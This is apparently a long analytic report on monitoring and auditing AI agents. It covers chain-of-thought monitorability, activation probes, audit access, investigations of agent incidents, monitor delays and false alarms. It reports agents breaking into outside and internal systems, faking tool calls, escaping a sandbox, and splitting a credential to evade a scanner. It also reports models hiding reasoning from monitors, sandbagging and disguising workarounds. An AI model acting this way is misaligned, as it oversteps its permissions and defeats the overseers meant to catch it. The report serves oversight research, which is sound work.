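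The maths result is the most relevant to Korbak and colleagues' argument. Astra can solve problems about eight times as long without writing out its steps, so it needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

A model's control over the form of its reasoning is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which instruction and evaluation the researchers used. But in one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and the monitor then missed some attacks it had always caught before. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

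OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs. Researchers asked it to do a coding task while secretly solving hard maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with the full record detected this every time. So the argument from necessity still seems to hold for hard tasks, although it may now cover a smaller share of harmful tasks.

These results show what Astra can do in tests, often when instructed to, not how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. But some of that evidence also comes from reading Astra's chains of thought, so a decline in monitorability makes it harder to confirm that behaviour has improved.

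Other developers report milder versions of the trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's view that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning. Davies and Bearman checked what the three developers disclose about five aspects of monitorability. All three fully reported how much the chain of thought improves monitoring but only partly reported the other four aspects, including faithfulness. Since the developers use different tests, nobody can reliably rank their models by monitorability.

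### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. In the same analysis, OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some of the training for released models. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

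OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant grading of Astra's reasoning took place. Astra's control over its reasoning still grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen with earlier models and could not yet explain. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may be necessary to prevent that growth, but it evidently wasn't enough in Astra's case.

Korbak and colleagues had anticipated less direct pressures, such as training a model's answers to look good. This may change its reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds poorly specified rewards to these threats. A customer can't tell from a transcript whether any of this has happened, and would have to rely on what the developer discloses about how it trained the model.

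### Should oversight rest on it?

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, make the best-known case for monitoring chains of thought. They concede that the method is imperfect, but point out that every known method of oversight is, and that techniques for interpreting a model's internal computation were not yet practical for monitoring agents. They also argue that a chain of thought can reveal a model's goals before it has done anything wrong, which a record of actions can't do. They recommend that developers publish monitorability scores and consider them when making decisions about training and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

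OpenAI's release of Astra is a fair test of that advice. The company measured and published the decline, then released the model anyway, citing its better behaviour in other tests. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chains of thought will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give them. Other critics worry about looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and so can reason more before they write. Press reports described Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself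 than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, called for an industry standard.

A new design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that doesn't generate text one token at a time and found it about as monitorable as its conventional counterpart, even though its chains of thought were shorter.

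The two camps partly agree. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could do the task without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI now concedes that if later models decline as Astra did, it would soon have much less confidence that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence supports reading chains of thought wherever they are available, because this reveals things that actions alone don't, but it doesn't support a safety case that depends on finding nothing in them, especially for a model whose monitorability nobody has measured.

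### What a transcript can settle about motive

Some questions close to motive have clear answers in a transcript. If the model wrote in span 4 that Maria Keller's account was 4471, then entered 4417 in the tool call, the bank knows the model had the right number and made the error later. If the model wrote that it was closing 4417 because of an instruction in a message, and that message is in the trace, the bank has strong evidence that the message influenced the action.

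If the model did not mention the message, the bank has learned much less. Let p be the chance, before anyone reads the reasoning, that the message influenced the agent. Let d be the rate at which the model discloses such influences, and assume that it never credits a message that had no effect. Then:

```
P(influenced | not mentioned) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]
```

If p is 50% and the model discloses as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the hint experiments, the chance falls only to 43%. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's disclosure rate, it falls to about 9%. So the bank needs to know which model wrote the reasoning and how that model performed in tests. Even then, a rate measured on multiple-choice questions may not apply to closing accounts.

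If the bank had the full context of span 4 and continued access to the same model version, it could learn more by repeating the step a few hundred times, varying the order of the two accounts. If the agent picked the last account on the list far more often than the first, the order would be a cause, regardless of what the model had written about it. The hint experiments work the same way, and this test requires only remote access. It would show what tends to make the agent fail, which may not be what went wrong in the original run.

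The bank could also question the agent about its choice. In OpenAI's 2025 study, asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved monitoring. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought the model wrote in response, and the answers alone helped less. A customer who receives only answers or summaries would therefore lose much of this benefit. OpenAI called the results preliminary.

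METR's conclusion about the July agents has better support than any single explanation could have. A long attack on another company's servers takes a lot of planning, the kind of work models most need to write down. The investigators could also compare what the agents wrote with what they did across many runs. This is good evidence about the agents' plans and immediate aims, but weaker evidence about why they were willing to attack another company at all. That willingness may have come from training and need not appear in any step they wrote.

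The wording of a chain of thought can also mislead an overseer about a model's motive. In tests where a coding task had no honest solution, OpenAI found that Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a rule, while Astra often described a similar workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate, but an overseer who relied on Astra's description would still think its conduct more innocent than it was.

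Transcripts are least reliable for telling a deliberate failure from an honest one. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, which received the full record except for the instruction, flagged almost none of either model's runs. A wrong answer or account number looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

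## What does direct access to the model add to its transcript?

If the bank's agent closed the wrong account, its transcript would not show whether it did so deliberately or by mistake. The difference would be in what the model computed as it wrote, so the bank would need some form of access to the model to look for it.

### A ladder of access

Each row of the table gives a question about the closures that the rows above it would not normally answer.

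| Access | A question it newly answers |
|---|---|
| Totals | Did the agent close more accounts this week than last week? |
| Selected logs | Which run closed account 4417? |
| Full transcripts with raw reasoning | Had the agent seen the right number when it chose the wrong one? |
| Permission to query the model | Does this model often confuse similar numbers? |
| Permission to rerun it with changed inputs | Would it have chosen 4417 if the search had listed the two accounts in the other order? |
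| Activations and weights | Did the model internally connect 4417 with Martin Keller as it wrote the tool call? |
| Training data, machines and staff | Did training reward the model for finishing requests without checking names? |

Anyone with an account can query a commercial model, for example by giving it a hundred pairs of similar numbers. A rerun requires more than an account, because the bank has to restore the model's full input from span 4 before changing one detail.

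Overseers don't always gain access in this order. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigators could read raw reasoning and talk to OpenAI's staff, but they could not query the model behind most of the attack.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access for auditors. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), and the gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or weight would change the output. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

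### Recomputing the activations

A transcript is worth more to someone who also holds the weights. In a standard language model, the activations at any point follow from the weights and the tokens up to that point:

```
h = f(weights, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)
```

The only random step in generating text is picking each new token from the model's probabilities, and the transcript records which token was picked. Anyone with the weights can therefore run the recorded tokens through the model months later and recover the activations, even if nobody stored them.

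Few developers would want to store them all. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number:

```
80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token
1,000,000 tokens ≈ 1.3 terabytes
```

The text of a million tokens takes up only a few megabytes, so a developer can keep it and recompute the activations for whichever steps look suspicious. This also works for looped transformers, because the weights and tokens still determine their extra passes through the layers.

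The holder needs the exact version of the model. The weights change during training, so the holder has to match a transcript from a training run with the checkpoint that produced it. The holder also needs any images and every token the model received, including standing instructions, tool descriptions, the hidden markers between messages, and the raw reasoning rather than a summary of it. If the harness cut old material from the context, the holder needs the shortened version that the model received at each step.

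Contracts can leave different companies holding the pieces needed to recompute a model's activations. Under the zero-retention arrangement for Codex, the customer keeps the encrypted reasoning while OpenAI keeps the decryption key and the weights, so they could recompute the activations after an incident only by working together.

Overseers can still recompute a model's activations correctly from some falsified transcripts. METR found that the July agents' technique for faking a tool call did not let them see any output missing from the transcript. Even where the transcript misreported what the machine did, it accurately recorded what the model read, which is what the activations are recomputed from.

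Recomputed activations may still differ slightly from the originals. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and a busy server may use a different order from an idle one. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). When an investigator only recomputes activations, rounding errors can't change the text, because the transcript fixes every token. Differences may be larger in models that route each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, since a tiny change could alter the route.

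The weights and tokens also aren't enough to recreate the environment the agent acted in. The bank could recompute span 4, but it would need a copy of its database from that day to learn what the agent would have done after choosing the right account. To rerun the July incident in full, OpenAI would need to recreate the message board and the hundreds of other agents writing on it.

### How a probe works

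People can't read a model's activations the way they read a transcript. One way to extract information from activations is to use a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input.

Suppose a developer wants a probe for deception. It first collects texts for which it knows the answer, such as replies a model wrote under instructions to be honest and others it wrote under instructions to lie. It runs each text through the model and saves the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, h. It then searches for a list of multipliers, w, and a constant, b, that give the deceptive texts high scores and the honest ones low scores:

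```
score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))
```

For example, with only two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), and with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations, and often averages the result over all the tokens in a reply.

Next, the developer runs the probe on ordinary conversations and sets a threshold that flags an acceptable share of them, perhaps 1%. Finally, the developer tests the probe on kinds of deception that the training texts didn't include, because the probe might only have learned to recognise the wording of the instruction to lie.

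A high score means that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, but it doesn't establish that deception caused the action. Researchers can test for a cause by adding or removing the pattern while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes, but this requires control of the model.

### Probes in tests, products and audits

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built a probe of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They tested it on cases that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test, which is the kind of failure that is hardest to detect from a transcript. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still did not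 consider this good enough for a robust defence.

If only ten of the bank's 10,000 weekly runs were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would flag nearly all ten, along with about 100 honest runs. Only about one alert in eleven would be real. A small team could review 110 runs a week, but letting the probe stop runs automatically would interrupt many honest ones.

Companies have put probes into products mainly to catch misuse by customers. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes did poorly on inputs much longer than those they were trained on, which would be a serious weakness in monitoring agents. The paper introduces probes that handle long inputs better, and reports that combining a probe with a language-model monitor gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since used probes in public versions of Gemini.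 Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar combination, which used one-fortieth as much compute as a baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

These results may not carry over to misbehaving agents. A developer can write thousands of dangerous requests to train a probe on, but it has few real examples of an agent secretly working against it, so it has to train the probe mostly on staged ones.

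Anthropic also used activations when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it recognised a test. Researchers found activation patterns connected with this recognition, suppressed them and repeated the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Someone with only the original transcripts could have suspected that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, but could not have checked.

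### Can auditors manage with queries alone?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but no finite number of good answers proves that there is no such input. If n random queries produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate p is below about 3/n:

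```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n
```

If an auditor runs 10,000 queries and sees no failures, the model could still fail as many as 3,000 times in its next ten million requests. Even that limit assumes that the auditor's queries resemble real requests. The auditor would probably never find a failure that depends on one rare phrase.

An auditor who can only query a system also can't study its parts separately. A model may look safe because a filter blocks its worst answers, and the auditor can't tell how the model would behave without the filter. If the developer knows what the auditor will ask, it can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

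An auditor with the model's weights can search for failures more systematically, using gradients to find inputs that make a bad answer more likely. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking a downloadable model, then trying the same inputs on the closed ones. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to check whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Sometimes a few examples are enough to restore them.

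White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be using that information. But the strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search for a classifier was, because the model could hold the information in a form that a simple probe misses.

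*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument more directly. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only query the model failed. The evidence is limited because the study had only four teams and one planted objective, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

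*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and notes that queries work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how a system behaves in practice. Seeing behaviour in practice matters for agents, because what they do depends on their harness and tools as well as their weights. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a problem that appears only in the product. But this is a reason to test the whole agent in addition to studying its weights, and the paper leaves open when auditors should have more than black-box access.

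### Security and cost

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors could work with a model's weights while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This is their reply to the main objection to giving auditors the weights, which is that someone might leak or steal them. An auditor could debug code on a mock model, then submit it through a remote interface to run on the real model and receive the results. The developer would have to refuse some requests, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered the design of such an interface an open problem, and suggested a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

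Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors work under confidentiality contracts and professional rules that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

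Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of credit. It also reported that attackers probed its public systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. These attacks are a good reason to keep weights on the developer's premises, although the July incident showed that those premises aren't necessarily secure either.

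The costs of direct access and querying are harder to compare. On-site inspection is expensive, and Casper and colleagues concede that nobody had managed to scale a thorough analysis of a model's internals. Each query costs less, but an auditor searching with gradients may need far fewer attempts.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July incident is the best-documented case of outsiders examining a serious failure on a developer's terms. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the evaluation had contributed to the incident.

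OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

The investigators worked on site but could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request it, and OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had no access to the research model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

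OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the raw reasoning to thirty, though METR's private report had more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the report.

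Without access to the main model, METR could not test its explanations properly. For example, to check whether impossible tasks had led the agents to cheat, it would have needed to give the model similar but solvable tasks and count how often it still tried to cheat. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. With access, investigators could have tested this by removing the other agents' messages from a recorded context and running the model again. Both explanations are plausible given the transcripts, but METR can't tell from them how much each contributed.

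### A fuller inquiry, and the objections

METR published its own proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it accepted these terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to study its effect on the model's behaviour. METR acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months.

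METR was still grateful for the access it received. It praised OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming, said the broader datasets had greatly strengthened the report, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Critics objected that the team was too small, that the scope excluded the most important questions, and that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can redact it. They also argued that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR's account partly supports this last concern. It took no payment apart from the free computing credits, but it acknowledged worrying that companies might stop inviting investigators. It said this worry had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Despite these problems, the arrangement gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI didn't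 write.

### The September pledges

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research responded to the incident by calling for evaluators inside AI companies with access equivalent to an employee's. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, and those tests could not have caught a failure that arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research hoped to do the embedded evaluations itself.

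On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting evaluators of this kind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks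 the redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and pays it directly for its evaluation work.

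OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models' activations during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
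| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints from the training run and set its own priorities within it. This would let METR experiment on the models it is investigating, which it couldn't do with the main model in July. Goodfire's work makes the most direct use of activations in the programme. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

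Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' access was very narrow, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

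The assignments are also short. Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to Apollo Research's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

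## Do warnings arrive in time for someone to act?

OpenAI's outside assessors have weeks or months to work, but the run that closed Martin Keller's account took 9.4 seconds. Investigators can take their time explaining a harm, but an overseer trying to prevent one needs a warning before the harmful action, or at least before the agent has taken many more actions.

### Adding up the delays

Several things have to happen before an overseer can stop an agent. Software has to record what the agent did, and a monitor or a person has to flag the record. Someone then has to review the flag, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. If the agent takes r actions a minute throughout, the number it takes before the stop is:

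```
actions = r × (t_record + t_flag + t_review + t_decide + t_stop)
```

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute. If staff are notified after 30 minutes and need another 30 to decide what to do, the agent takes 1,200 actions even with no other delays. A hundred such agents would take 120,000. Because the delays add up, a company gains little by speeding up a step that is already fast. A monitor that reads a record in one second instead of sixty prevents only about 20 of roughly 1,200 actions per agent.

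The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, because an agent could spend all 1,200 reading files or do all its damage with the first. If one irreversible action does the damage, overseers can prevent it only if the total delay is shorter than the time between the first warning sign and that action. In the bank's trace, the first clear sign is the tool call in span 4, and the tool that closes the account finishes 0.6 seconds after it starts, which is too fast for any team of people to respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal evaluation in July 2026 left much more time, because they had reached the internet more than three days before the break-in.

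### After, during or before

An overseer can check an agent's work after a session, during it, or before each action. For example, an agent might work for eight hours at 20 actions a minute and do something harmful halfway through.

If the check comes after the session, the agent takes another 4,800 actions first, and the overseer can no longer stop the run. The review can still help limit the damage or prevent a repeat.

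If a monitor instead reads new activity every five minutes, it will reach the harmful action after two and a half minutes on average. If the monitor can pause the run itself, the agent will have taken about 50 more actions before it is stopped. If a person has to pause it, their response time adds to the delay.

Requiring approval before each action means that no further actions happen while a person decides, but someone has to make 9,600 decisions. At five seconds each, these would take more than 13 hours, longer than the session itself. In practice, a harness requires human approval only for certain kinds of action, or passes the decision to another model.

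### False alarms

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are seriously bad. Its monitor detects 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and a person needs ten minutes to review each alert:

```
true alerts  = 10 × 0.9 = 9
false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
review time  = 1,009 × 10 minutes ≈ 168 hours
```

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. This share is even lower than the deception probe's because bad sessions are much rarer here. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 110,000 good sessions.

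False alarms also add to the delay. Doing 168 hours of review a day would require seven people on duty at all times. With only six on duty, the company can clear 864 alerts a day and will fall behind by another 145 each day. After a week, a new alert would wait about 28 hours for review, even if the monitor raised it within seconds. The reviewers could start with the alerts that the monitor rates most severe, but this helps only if the ratings are accurate.

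Alternatively, the company could let the monitor pause sessions without waiting for a person. It would pause about 1,000 honest sessions out of a million, which most users would probably tolerate, along with nine bad ones. Someone would still have to decide which of the paused sessions should resume.

### OpenAI's monitors

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months on coding agents used by its own staff. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the whole record of a session, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It rates the severity of anything suspicious and alerts the people who investigate. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

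In those five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation triggered the highest level. A small team could properly examine the moderate alerts, which averaged about seven a day. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the example above, ten million runs would have produced 10,000 false alerts, so OpenAI's monitor must have a much lower false-alarm rate for moderate alerts.

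The low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction employees had reported separately, but employees probably report the cases that are easiest to notice. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than monitoring real use.

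IT Brief UK reports a case in which a monitor came too late to affect the original session but helped improve later ones. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it, partly by building a payload in small steps so that none of them looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

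Review after the session is less useful when sessions last for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, in limited internal use, that was much more persistent than its predecessors. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results to a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

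The same model got past a check on individual actions. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of credential, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Someone approving these steps one at a time might have accepted each of them.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions while the run is still in progress. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones.

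That test is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and said the model did not always repeat its misbehavior when replayed. One miss that OpenAI rated as low severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI also said that the first version of the system was deliberately conservative and that it had since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It aimed to do this without weakening the safeguards, but published no figures that outsiders could use to check.

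### The August targets

OpenAI published its account of that monitor on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were running in evaluations, and OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. A company can monitor more than 99.9% of one kind of traffic and still not know what its agents are doing elsewhere.

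In August, OpenAI said it was extending this monitoring and aimed to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

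The most important change may be that the new rule makes staff uncertainty a reason to pause an evaluation. In June, on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert.

The events of 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, give some idea of what this could achieve. Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. If they had met the new targets, they would have paused the runs within an hour:

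| Time on 19 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert |
| 13:03 | Latest time for a pause under the August targets |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take control of the machine beneath it |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

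All three of the agents' actions in the table came after 13:03, so a response within an hour of the first alert could have prevented them. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that responders could have connected it to the right evaluation within that hour. OpenAI might also miss its targets on a busy night.

### Would the monitor have caught the July breach?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline in the same document makes this plausible. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and the first Hugging Face server disclosed internal data to them at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. A monitor could have taken 52 hours to raise an alert and still given a day's warning.

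There were also many signs that overseers could have noticed. By the end of 9 July, agents had taken control of the virtual machine around a sandbox and used leaked credentials to store files at an outside company. The models were often explicit in their chains of thought, at least about trying to deceive the evaluation's scorer. OpenAI separately tested the reviewing model it offers Codex users, which checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested.

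But OpenAI made the claim about its own product after it knew what had happened, and it did not explain how it had tested the monitor. It also gave no false-alarm rate, which is especially important here because the agents' task was to exploit vulnerable software. A monitor that looks for hacking would find signs of it in almost every run, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs. If the monitor had wrongly paged staff about 1% of 20,000 runs, the real warning would have been among 200 false ones.

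Even if the monitor had paged someone in time, they might not have stopped the agents permanently, since the two earlier alerts didn't lead anyone to do that. The new rule about pausing might have changed this, but the claim about the monitor doesn't cover how anyone would have responded to a page.

A warning "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could also have come too late to protect the application that agents took over at Modal. They first ran their own code in it at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the first disclosure from Hugging Face, so the warning could have come before or after that point.

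Outsiders could check the claim by running the monitor on all stored transcripts from June and July, without telling reviewers which runs were involved, and counting how many pages it sends before the first useful one. METR is due to examine OpenAI's monitoring as part of the assessments announced in November, and this test would be a good use of its access.

### How carefully people approve actions

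When a person must approve an action before the system takes it, there is no delay to measure, so the value of approval depends on whether that person can recognise a dangerous action. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Finding out would require testing whether they approve a dangerous command.

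Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

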